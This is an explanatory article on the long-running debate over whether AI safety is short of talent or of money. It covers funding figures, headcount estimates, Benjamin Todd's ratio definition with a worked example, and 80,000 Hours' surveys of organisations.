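# Whether AI safety is short of talent or of money

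## What does it mean to be short of talent rather than money?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its technical researchers study how to make AI models behave as people intend, and how to notice when they do not. Others in the field work on regulation, forecasting, international agreements and public advocacy. Philanthropists have paid for much of this work, and since about 2015 the people who fund and staff it have disagreed over whether the field is short of talent or money. Some think donors have more money than the available people can use well, while others think there are capable people who can't get funding. A software engineer who worries about AI can retrain as a safety researcher, or keep a well-paid job and donate the money, and the better choice depends on what the field lacks.

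The argument began in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its founders started with a question about donations, and for years its most distinctive career was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In 2015, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the movement, began telling readers that many of them should do the work themselves instead of funding it. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from 80,000 Hours.

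### The funders, the money and the people

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011, and that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The new name reflects a wider circle of donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures. AI safety receives only part of Coefficient Giving's grants. The Next Web (2026) reported that about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 will go to global health charities.

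Two smaller funders come up often in the debate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies mainly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. The OpenAI Foundation is newer and has much more money, and it plans to spend at least $1 billion this year across all its causes. Frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) also use their own budgets to employ safety researchers.

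| Year | Money for AI safety | People working on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million from all sources, a forecast | no comparable count |
| 2022 | about $73 million from Open Philanthropy | about 400 (300 technical, 100 other) |
| 2024 | $168 million from Coefficient Giving | no comparable count |
| 2025 | $351 million to over $400 million from Coefficient Giving | about 1,100 (600 technical, 500 other) |
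| 2026 | over $1 billion planned by Coefficient Giving | no comparable count |

These figures are good enough to show the trend, but they do not form a consistent series. The first, that donors gave around $9 million in 2017, is from 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026. It appears to come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that Seb Farquhar first wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. Farquhar was writing in February 2017, so his $9.09 million was a forecast, and he called the data behind it "a very loose guess". A chart in the same post gives $10.5 million. The $9.09 million also includes about $2.1 million for safety researchers inside companies, at roughly $300,000 each, so donors and other non-commercial sources accounted for nearer $7 million.

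Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, privately told the organization that it gave over $400 million in 2025. Its published figure for that year, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $351 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training newcomers). The larger number may cover more kinds of work. Outsiders who add up public grant records get even lower totals. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million for 2024 across all the funders it includes, while Coefficient Giving alone reports $168 million for that year.

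The 2026 figure is a plan that has grown during the year. In spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to allocate around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By September it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone, having committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. These commitments can cover several years of spending. The 2026 total includes a three-year grant of $68 million to the research group Epoch AI. Farquhar, by contrast, tried to count money in the year the work took place.

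The headcounts also come from McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, and he repeated the exercise in September 2025. He listed organisations and estimated the staff of each from its website, so some of his estimates were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the group had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had put 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. University researchers who do relevant work under another name are mostly missing. In March 2026, the journalist Parmy Olson suggested a smaller number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), writing that the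 people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, funding for AI safety has recently grown faster than the number of people working on it. The headcount rose by a factor of about 2.75 in the three years to 2025, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Whether this means people are now the scarce input depends on how "scarce" is defined.

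### Todd's definition as a ratio

The reference site Effective Altruism Concepts illustrates the difference with two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. The first has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable to hire. The second has under $1 million, just enough to cover its costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people who offered to work there. The first is more talent-constrained and the second more funding-constrained, and most real organisations fall somewhere in between.

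Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had put this more exactly in November 2015. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, he wrote that a cause lacks a type of talent, X, if adding a paid worker with that talent "would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". Economists speak of the marginal value of an input, meaning the progress that one more unit of it adds. Todd's definition then becomes a ratio:

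ratio for skill X = (marginal value of one more paid person with skill X) ÷ (marginal value of money equal to that person's salary)

The field is talent-constrained with respect to X if the ratio is well above 1, and funding-constrained if it is well below 1, since it would then gain more from the salary than from the person. Neither label is of much use when the ratio is near 1. Todd's "much more" does not set an exact threshold.

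Neither half of the ratio can be observed directly. Todd suggested asking leaders in a cause how they would trade extra funding against a potential hire. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the four named figures in the millions. Such a wide spread among four people in one field suggests that these estimates are rough.

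### A worked example

An invented field helps show how the ratio behaves. Its yearly output is L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is the number of researchers and K is the uncommitted money, which can be spent on computing, equipment, assistants and new projects. Economists often use functions of this shape because each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before, and either input can partly replace the other. The exponents are made up. The field has 10 researchers, $3 million in uncommitted money and a standard salary of $150,000.

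One more researcher adds 0.7 × output ÷ L, and one more dollar adds 0.3 × output ÷ K. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a researcher in dollars:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (K ÷ L) = 2.33 × $300,000 = $700,000

That is about 4.7 times a salary of $150,000, so the field is clearly talent-constrained. An eleventh researcher would raise output by about 6.9 per cent, while a donation of $150,000 would raise it by about 1.5 per cent.

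If a donor withdraws and the funds fall to $600,000, then by the same formula a researcher is worth 2.33 × $60,000, or $140,000, and the ratio drops to about 0.9. The number of researchers and their ability are unchanged, and an eleventh would still raise output by 6.9 per cent. But extra money now raises output more than it did before, so a donation of $150,000 would also raise it by about 6.9 per cent. (The ratio for the whole donation is almost exactly 1, slightly higher than for the first dollar, because the last dollars of a large gift add less than the first.) Whether a field is short of talent therefore always depends in part on how much money it has at the time, so any claim that it is should be dated.

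It also needs to specify a margin, because the value of another researcher changes as the field hires. Suppose that the field with $3 million starts hiring and pays each newcomer's first year out of the fund. The first hire is a bargain. After eleven hires, the field has 21 researchers and $1.35 million left, and another researcher is worth exactly the $150,000 one costs, so the ratio is 1. A twelfth hire would lower output slightly. Someone who heard "we badly need researchers" at the start and spent two years training because of it could finish to find that it was no longer true.

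The example also shows how a field can be short of both inputs. With $600,000 in the fund, another researcher and another $150,000 would each add almost 7 per cent, and the field would benefit from either. The ratio compares the two inputs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether both are very useful or both nearly useless. A multiplier in front of the formula could stand for the quality of the field's ideas and management. Doubling the multiplier doubles what every researcher and every dollar adds but leaves the ratio unchanged. If the multiplier is close to zero, neither people nor money will help much, whatever the ratio. Todd allowed for these cases when he wrote that many causes lack both money and talent, and that others are intractable even with more of each.

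Todd also gave a version for economists, but it is not equivalent. It compares elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by one per cent. On this version, a cause is talent-constrained if the elasticity for talent X is much higher than the elasticity for the funding required to pay for that talent. In the invented field, if the funding is taken to be the whole fund, the elasticities are the exponents, 0.7 and 0.3. They are the same at $3 million and at $600,000, so the field would count as talent-constrained however poor it became. The comparison with a salary is more useful because its result depends on how much money there is.

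### Higher marginal value and binding constraints

People in this debate often speak of "constraints" and "bottlenecks", and both words imply something stronger than a ratio above 1. In optimisation, a constraint binds if relaxing it would improve the result. A constraint with room to spare is slack, and relaxing it changes nothing. The usual example is a production line, where the slowest machine limits output and speeding up any other machine doesn't increase it.

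Suppose the invented field worked like that, and each researcher needed exactly $60,000 of computing and could not use more. Ten researchers would use $600,000 and leave the other $2.4 million unspent, so a further million would add nothing. If the fund fell to $480,000, only eight of the ten could work, and hiring another would add nothing. In such a field, the question "talent or money?" has a single answer unless the fund exactly covers the computing its researchers need.

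AI safety does not seem to be that kind of field. More people get some more work done, and so does more money, if only by paying for more computing or for slightly less promising people. Todd himself wrote that there is "always some conversion rate between money and talent", and that in a talent-constrained cause the conversion is hard and slow. He defended the weaker claim that people have the higher marginal value. The difference matters most to donors. Someone who hears "talent-constrained" in the strict sense will conclude that a donation is pointless, but in the invented field, at a ratio of 4.7, a gift of $150,000 still raises output by 1.5 per cent.

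A funder who sees a ratio of 4.7 has good reason to spend money on producing more researchers, for instance by paying for training, until the ratio approaches 1. If the ratio stays far above 1 for years, something must be slowing that process. Todd thought that the necessary skills took many years to acquire and that few people were interested. People also disagree about whether employers could simply have paid more.

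### The 2018 correction

People soon stopped specifying the X in Todd's definition and just said that AI safety, or effective altruism as a whole, was "talent-constrained". Many readers took this to mean that any gifted person could find a job there. In 2018, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame and published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which answers nine misconceptions. The corrected claims are as follows.

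1. Fields lack specific skills and abilities. They rarely lack "talent" in general.
2. A shortage is a matter of degree. Donations usually remain valuable even where a skill is the scarcest input.
3. Shortages of skill and of money are not opposites. An organisation can have one, both or neither.
4. Shortages differ between problems. Global health needs money more than work on global catastrophic risks does.
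5. The jobs in question are not only at effective altruism organisations. Universities, governments and companies could take on far more people.
6. An employer who puts a high value on a recent hire need not make further hiring a priority, since a hiring round brings costs, delays and risk.
7. A shortage does not make jobs easy to get. If a typical employer accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, one who is three times as keen still turns most of them away.
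8. Higher salaries do not always end a shortage.
9. Shortages can change quickly. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew more good applicants than employers could rank.

A talent shortage is a shortage of particular kinds of people. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours made this point with a comparison: "If you have a 'tool gap', it really matters which tool." For AI it named four profiles. Three required an understanding of the safety problem: machine-learning researchers, especially those able to do work that defines the field; people who can run a non-profit of under 50 staff or an academic institute; and people with the policy expertise and standing to hold influential government posts. The fourth was researchers who can sort a confused area of strategy or policy into questions that others can work on. Each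 profile has its own ratio, so a field might have a ratio of 5 for people who can lead research and below 1 for recent graduates who need supervision, and an average of the two would describe neither group. A field can also have a shortage and a long queue of applicants at the same time, because the more exactly an employer must specify the person, the fewer people can fill the post.

80,000 Hours proposed that people stop choosing between talent and money and ask which of eight bottlenecks a field faces: funding, insights, awareness and support, political capital, coordination, community building, logistics and operations, and leadership and management. Only the first is money, and several of the others are not obviously people. A survey it ran the same year gave the proposal some support, because several organisations reported that they were short of neither funds nor skills. Weak management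 or an unclear plan would produce that answer. Both would appear as a low multiplier in the worked example, but a choice between talent and money leaves them out.

Organisations tend to describe what they need over the next year or so, but someone starting a doctorate is betting on what organisations will need 5 to 20 years later. 80,000 Hours advised such people to keep a backup plan.

The correction did not settle on one definition. 80,000 Hours continued to call a single organisation talent-constrained if a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The answer depends on what that person could earn elsewhere. In the invented field with $3 million, where a researcher is worth $700,000, a candidate who could donate $50,000 a year should take the job and one who could donate $1 million should not. A commenter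 on the forum found this confusing and proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained when it cannot reasonably easily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. This is closer to what most people would understand by the phrase, but it drops the comparison with donations, which was the reason for raising the question.

In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a warning to Todd's original article that it could mislead anyone who read it without the later clarifications. People still make the general claim, however. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote of AI safety and biosecurity that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", without saying which kinds of people. By then 80,000 Hours had followed its own advice and named one scarce occupation, grantmaking, which means finding, evaluating and recommending projects for a funder to support.

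## Why was money thought plentiful from 2015 to 2022?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the claim during a conference call about careers. He said more money would certainly help but did not feel like the greatest need, because GiveWell was "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". 80,000 Hours later quoted the remark and dated it to 2013, though Karnofsky's *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (2014) places the call on 23 January 2014. He was talking about GiveWell, not AI safety. GiveWell already had Good Ventures as a donor but struggled to find people who knew how to get particular things done. He thought this might be temporary.

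Benjamin Todd generalised from such remarks in a November 2015 essay. He argued that members of effective altruism kept finding causes that lacked money because they had looked for them. One claim he disputed, from a forum post, was that 50 to 80 per cent of members should earn to give in the long run. The post relied on the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that needs only a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked the foundation precisely because it could use so much money and so few people. Anyone who started instead from GiveWell itself, or from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, would reach the opposite conclusion. This is a good reply, but it also means that hand-picked examples cannot show whether a whole movement is short of talent or of money, so each cause needs its own evidence.

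### The evidence on AI safety in 2015

Todd gave one paragraph of evidence on AI safety. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had won large academic grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill all their posts. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought too few people could do it.

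Musk's money provided $6 million for the first round of the grants competition, which the institute had to pay out evenly at $2 million a year. Two of the leading groups in the field, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, together spent roughly that much a year, judging by the budgets in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total.

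Money was the limit for a while in 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications and concluded that, with $6 million, the institute would have to turn down promising work. They attended the review panel's June meeting and settled on a grant of $1,186,000, which would cover every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. The institute funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of its reviewers had implied. This supports Todd's reading, since a rich donor looked for good AI safety research to fund and stopped after $1.2 million.

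But the number of proposals depended partly on how much money was available. The institute had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several applicants complained that the grants were hardly worth the effort of applying. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds, perhaps partly for this reason. The competition was also the first of its kind and had a short timetable, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers larger and steadier funding would have attracted.

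Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding until Open Philanthropy contributed. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Many of the projects ran on about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. The extra million dollars therefore added research, and it went to people who had been working with very little money. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident that they had been worth his time.

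The rest of Todd's evidence is harder to assess. He predicted only that FHI and the Cambridge centre "may not be able" to fill their posts. He did not name the billionaires, so nobody else could find out how much they would have given or what kind of researcher they were waiting for. Open Philanthropy, which had worked hard to map the other funders, had a different impression. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no other private funder in the field on Musk's scale, and that Musk had moved on to OpenAI. A year later Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that few other funders had come in. The billionaires may well have existed and been waiting for better candidates. But Todd treated money they might give in better circumstances as if it were nearly in hand,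 when organisations could not yet pay salaries with it.

### Why Open Philanthropy held back

Open Philanthropy had access to much more money than it was giving away. Its funder, Good Ventures, hoped to give away several billion dollars over the coming decades, but in 2014 it gave only about $15 million to GiveWell's top charities and $8 million on Open Philanthropy's advice. Karnofsky explained why in GiveWell's *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be recommending more/larger grants?* (November 2015). His team could have given much more by checking grants less carefully or by asking others to distribute the money. It had chosen to hire and train staff first, because a specialist it trusted could eventually recommend tens of millions of dollars a year with little supervision.

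Todd quoted this post as confirmation that giving would soon "rise sharply". He did not mention its longer forecast of a good chance that, within five to ten years, there would be more giving opportunities than dollars to fund them. That forecast came from the funder whose wealth was Todd's main reason to expect a lasting surplus. Karnofsky noted that foundations giving several hundred million dollars a year mostly regard their money as scarce and find their choices hard.

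Open Philanthropy also gave reasons specific to AI. In March 2015 it called the field "relatively thin" and was unsure what would be left to fund after Musk's gift. By April 2016 its staff had doubled and AI had become a major priority, but only for staff time. Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, set a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set no target for AI, and wrote that a shortage of managers was holding the organisation back.

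The following month Karnofsky wrote that AI offered few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that his staff could investigate quickly, and that Open Philanthropy was "short on capacity relative to funding". He also feared doing harm, for instance by encouraging alarmist press coverage that might lead to premature regulation. Yet he believed that some existing AI risk organisations had substantial room for more funding. Their most likely funder had plenty of money but lacked the staff time to decide what was worth supporting, so neither "talent-constrained" nor "funding-constrained" describes the situation well.

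In a 2017 talk, Dewey said Open Philanthropy did not know how to build a field for AI strategy, the work of deciding what governments and companies should do as AI advances, because no academic discipline already held people with the right mix of skills. For technical research, however, he said that philanthropic money "can just directly have an impact". He had made large grants to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, mostly to support students through their professors, and he was planning fellowships for doctoral students. Todd had doubted that higher salaries would help much, but by Dewey's account many people in machine-learning departments already had most of the skills, and grants could interest them in the problem.

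### The forecast and the figures for 2021

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, because many of them had only just started lucrative careers. Open Philanthropy, which was then giving tens of millions of dollars a year, might eventually spend as much as $8 billion. At a 5 per cent return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year. He saw nothing that would increase the supply of people to match.

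In a footnote he gave a reason the shortage might last, which he marked as especially uncertain. A donor who pays computer scientists to study catastrophic risk when they do not care about it cannot easily tell whether their work is any good, because the questions are vague and progress is hard to see. The donor will therefore first fund trusted people who share the concern. When those run out, the donor must either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay far more for it, and either way each dollar buys less. Open Philanthropy's experience gave this argument some support, since after its first grants it had become more worried about researchers who presented their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

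Todd returned to the subject in July 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* He warned that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head and that the total for committed funds could easily be wrong by $10 billion. The figures cover effective altruism as a whole because he had no separate ones for AI safety.

| | 2015 | 2020–21 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | about $10 billion | about $46 billion | 4.6-fold |
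| Committed funds without FTX | about $10 billion | about $30 billion | 3-fold |
| Money given per year | about $160 million | about $420 million | 2.6-fold |
| Active members | about 2,500 | about 7,400 | 3-fold |

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019, went bankrupt in November 2022. Todd had counted $16.5 billion of its founders' wealth as committed to the movement, and the row without FTX subtracts that sum. The figure of 2,500 members in 2015 comes from an illustration whose numbers Todd called "semi-made-up", though it fits his estimate that membership grew 10 to 20 per cent a year from 2018 to 2020, and faster before that. He calculated that committed funds grew 37 per cent a year by spreading the growth over five years. Over six years, the rate is about 29 per cent.

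Todd had been right about Open Philanthropy. Its grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, then held steady for several years so that it could review its progress and build up staff. Meanwhile, Dustin Moskovitz's fortune grew from $8 billion to $25 billion. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's grants were averaging about $240 million a year, well short of what Todd had said it would need to give to spend down the original $8 billion. Much of the growth in committed funds therefore came from rising share prices and had not yet been turned into grants.

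The tenfold rise in earning to give does not appear in Todd's later figures. The closest comparison is GiveWell's donors other than Open Philanthropy, who gave about $40 million in 2015 and $80 million in 2019, and were expected to give perhaps $120 million in 2020. Todd's impression was that several other groups of smaller donors had more than doubled their giving in five years.

He was also too pessimistic about people. Active membership roughly tripled, growing slightly faster than the money given each year. Committed funds grew faster than membership, but only because of FTX. They rose from about $4 million per active member in 2015 to about $6.2 million in 2021, but without FTX the 2021 figure is again $4 million. Todd had thought that people might be catching up with committed funds between 2017 and 2019, but changed his mind because of rising asset prices and FTX's latest funding round.

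Critics have also questioned the membership figures. *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?* found that Google searches for the movement peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about their 2015 level. In a talk published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd accepted that the inflow of newcomers was not growing and called this bad. But he thought the number of highly engaged people was a better measure, and by 2021 he counted about 2,600. People can take several years to become that involved after hearing of the movement, so this number could keep rising for a while after interest had levelled off.

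### The funding overhang

Todd used the phrase "funding overhang" for committed money beyond what the movement's people could use well. His illustration assumed that donors could spend 2 per cent of their capital each year forever, and that they would employ 30 per cent of active members at $100,000 each:

yearly overhang = 2% × committed funds − 30% × members × $100,000

For 2015 this gives $200 million − $75 million = $125 million. For 2021, with the figures rounded up to $50 billion and 7,500 people, it gives $1,000 million − $225 million = $775 million. Leaving out FTX reduces the funds to $30 billion and the overhang to $375 million, which is still three times the 2015 figure. As Todd pointed out, such an overhang grows in dollars even when money and people grow at the same rate.

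The formula's weak point is its estimate of spending, which covers only salaries. Donors were already giving about $420 million a year, nearly twice that estimate, because they also paid for things like malaria prevention and research by outsiders. Todd agreed that surplus money need not be wasted, since donors can invest it or employ people outside the movement. But he thought they would miss some especially good projects that needed people who shared the movement's way of thinking. He also thought the overhang was mainly in "longtermist" causes (those concerned with the long-run future, including AI safety) and in building the movement, and was less obvious in global health. Yet the $46 billion includes money that its owners will give to global health, so the formula overstates how much was available for AI safety researchers.

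A second estimate compared the funds with the value of the members' future work. If a person's labour is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and an average career has 20 years left, each member's future work is worth $1 million to $10 million, and that of all 7,400 members is worth $7.4 billion to $74 billion. Todd's central guess was $20 billion, well below the $46 billion committed. He noted that human capital is worth more than physical capital in most economies, so the movement was probably unusual. But the range extends above $46 billion, so this method alone could not show that money was the more plentiful input.

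About 85 per cent of the committed funds came from two sources, Moskovitz and the founders of FTX. Todd wrote that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value, and that its founders would depress the price if they tried to sell a large part of their holdings. Even so, he expected the overhang to last at least another five years.

### The objection that causes differ

Todd had made exceptions from the start. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators told him that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of keen volunteers and not enough money to hire them, so farm animal welfare was short of funds. Todd also made an exception for cash transfers to very poor people, which can absorb enormous sums.

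Other members thought that these exceptions undermined the general claim. They argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people were misunderstanding each other because they treated the whole movement as one case. Global poverty charities could use many millions of dollars more, they said, while AI projects mostly had good funding and needed researchers and operations staff. Todd agreed that needs differed by cause, but replied that the general claim was about the causes that 80,000 Hours ranked highest. He said people who shared the movement's aims could usually do more by working on those causes than by earning to give. That position is reasonable, but the claim then depends on the ranking, so someone who put global poverty first had little reason to accept it.

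In September 2017 Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that charities in the field now needed people more than money. He said this had changed over the previous two years, largely because of Open Philanthropy's arrival and a few other generous donors. One large funder had been enough to change which was scarcer, much as the donor's withdrawal did in the invented field above. The same could happen in AI safety, which also depended heavily on a few donors' fortunes.

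### What people were told to do

In 2015 Todd advised members of the movement to earn to give less, start fewer fundraising projects and build expertise. He suggested doctorates, especially in economics, and jobs in think tanks and the civil service. He still recommended earning to give to some people, such as those with a real gift for quantitative trading or those who had no idea yet which cause to support. By 2020 he was describing the shortage more specifically. In a podcast, 80,000 Hours said the movement had first lacked money, then talented people in general, and now lacked particular skills and the managers to train newcomers.

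The 2021 article made the same diagnosis. The scarcest people were researchers who could think of ways to spend large sums well, founders and managers who could run the resulting projects, and grantmakers who could judge them. 80,000 Hours said money had been slower to reach AI safety partly because the field, unlike biosecurity, had started without a research community that could turn donations into work. Todd described FTX as arguably a huge vindication of earning to give, since its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become rich and planned to donate most of his fortune. But that fortune also made other people's donations less valuable, so Todd urged people early in their careers to look at other options first.

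He thought donors could still help despite the "overhang". Smaller donors could support individuals and unusual projects that Open Philanthropy was too big to deal with, or give to causes that still lacked money. They could also invest their money and give it later, preferably choosing assets unlike Facebook and FTX, on which the movement already depended heavily. He became slightly more in favour of the movement as a whole giving sooner. Donors were spending about 1 per cent of their capital a year, while the median recommendation at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders was 3 per cent.

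Todd also estimated how much a new donor would have to give to be as valuable as a well-suited person. For one of the three leadership roles, his figure was typically more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, it was $400,000 to $4 million. He estimated that even a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a leadership role was worth $300,000 to $2 million a year, which is more than most people could donate. These were personal judgements, and he did not show how he reached them.

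## What did the surveys of organisations measure?

Besides Todd's estimates, 80,000 Hours had asked employers what they lacked. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) describes the first survey, of 16 organisations in August 2016. Three larger surveys followed, and people cited them for years as evidence that effective altruism, and AI safety with it, was short of talent.

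### Who answered, and how they rated themselves

In all three surveys, respondents rated how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisation back. Most respondents were people invited to the Leaders Forum, a small annual meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) sought responses from at least one person at every organisation that had full-time staff and was founded by committed members of the movement. The Centre published the third survey as *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* (2019).

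| Survey | Answered | Asked | Scale | Talent | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 38 | 44 | 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| June 2018 | 37 | 55 | 0 to 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| July 2019 | 33 | 56 | 1 to 5 | about 3 | about 1 |

The 2019 ratings are rough. On the new scale, a 1 for funding meant that cost was never a practical limit, and a 5 meant that the organisation was thinking of shrinking to avoid running out of money. An average could be exactly 1 only if everyone chose the lowest answer, so the figure is better read as a typical response. The 2018 averages would be 3.8 and 2.5 on this scale. Both shortages therefore look milder in 2019, but the Centre judged that views had changed very little.

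In 2017 80,000 Hours checked the ratings with another question. It asked how much more good an organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled instead. The median answers from 18 people were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. People were again valued above money, but by much less than the ratings imply, and the 28 per cent gain suggests that the organisations could still use more money. The comparison is also loose, because a bigger pool of applicants is not the same as a bigger staff.

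Many respondents named a shortage of something other than talent or money. In 2019 they most often added management and the capacity to train new staff, and several people scored these at 4 or 5 out of 5. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Under that survey's definitions, an organisation with many outstanding applicants but nobody to manage them should have rated its talent shortage at 1.

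The choice of respondents probably lowered the funding scores. Open Philanthropy, a funder with billions of dollars behind it, supplied more respondents than any other named organisation (five, four and six in the three years). Groups that had closed for lack of money, or had never raised enough to start, had nobody at the meeting. The Centre acknowledged that newer and smaller organisations might face different constraints. 80,000 Hours had itself noted in 2017 that donations at the time only just covered the large movement-building organisations, so there might be little money for new ones.

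When the 2019 results came out, one commenter calculated that about half the respondents worked in London and 30 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and thought that groups focused on the long-term future, especially AI, were over-represented. The Centre's director largely agreed. Three staff members had voted on a list of possible guests, and he said it was fair to regard those who came as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together". He thought the title had encouraged readers to give the results too much weight.

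### What the surveys contain on AI safety

The surveys included few AI people, though a reader interested only in AI safety would welcome an over-representation of them. Judging by the listed employers, seven or eight respondents a year came from organisations known for work on AI or existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), FHI and DeepMind. Most respondents wanted anonymity, and 80,000 Hours did not publish their individual answers, so outsiders cannot calculate separate talent and funding ratings for AI safety.

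Two other questions were more relevant to AI safety. In one, respondents picked up to six kinds of talent that effective altruism would need more of over the next five years. Technical expertise in machine learning or AI got 14 votes in 2017 and 19 in 2018, while government and policy experts got 23 both years. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a person to the community immediately, if that person could get a particular kind of job. Eighteen people answered.

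| A person able to get a job in | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $10 million |
| A senior US government security post related to AI | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $21.5 million |

These sums are for the whole future contribution of someone who could already pass the employer's selection, so they are little help in valuing a graduate who might not. Respondents also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would go to other grants to reduce catastrophic risks that year, and others that it would go to a global health grant thirty years later. Two respondents who agreed about how much the researcher would contribute could therefore have named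 very different sums.

### The price of a recent hire

The best-known results came from a question about existing staff. In 2018, respondents considered a typical recent junior or senior hire and named the compensation, paid that day, that would "make you indifferent about that person having to stop working for you", or for anyone else, for three years. Typical junior posts were research assistant, events organiser and web developer, and typical senior posts were director of research, director of operations and chief executive.

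| | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 23 | 26 | 24 | 27 |
| 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Median | $250,000 | $450,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Average | $1.3 million | $1.05 million | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 90th percentile | $1 million | $3.21 million | $19 million | $20 million |

The averages are not very useful. In 2017 the junior average was higher than the 90th percentile, so a few very large answers must have pulled it up. 80,000 Hours originally gave that year's senior average as $7.6 million, and leaving out one respondent reduced it to $3.6 million.

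80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, although the senior median had tripled. The wording had also changed: the 2017 question was about a three-year delay before a hire became available to anyone, while the 2018 question was about losing a colleague already at work. With about 25 answers to each, it would be unwise to read a trend into the difference.

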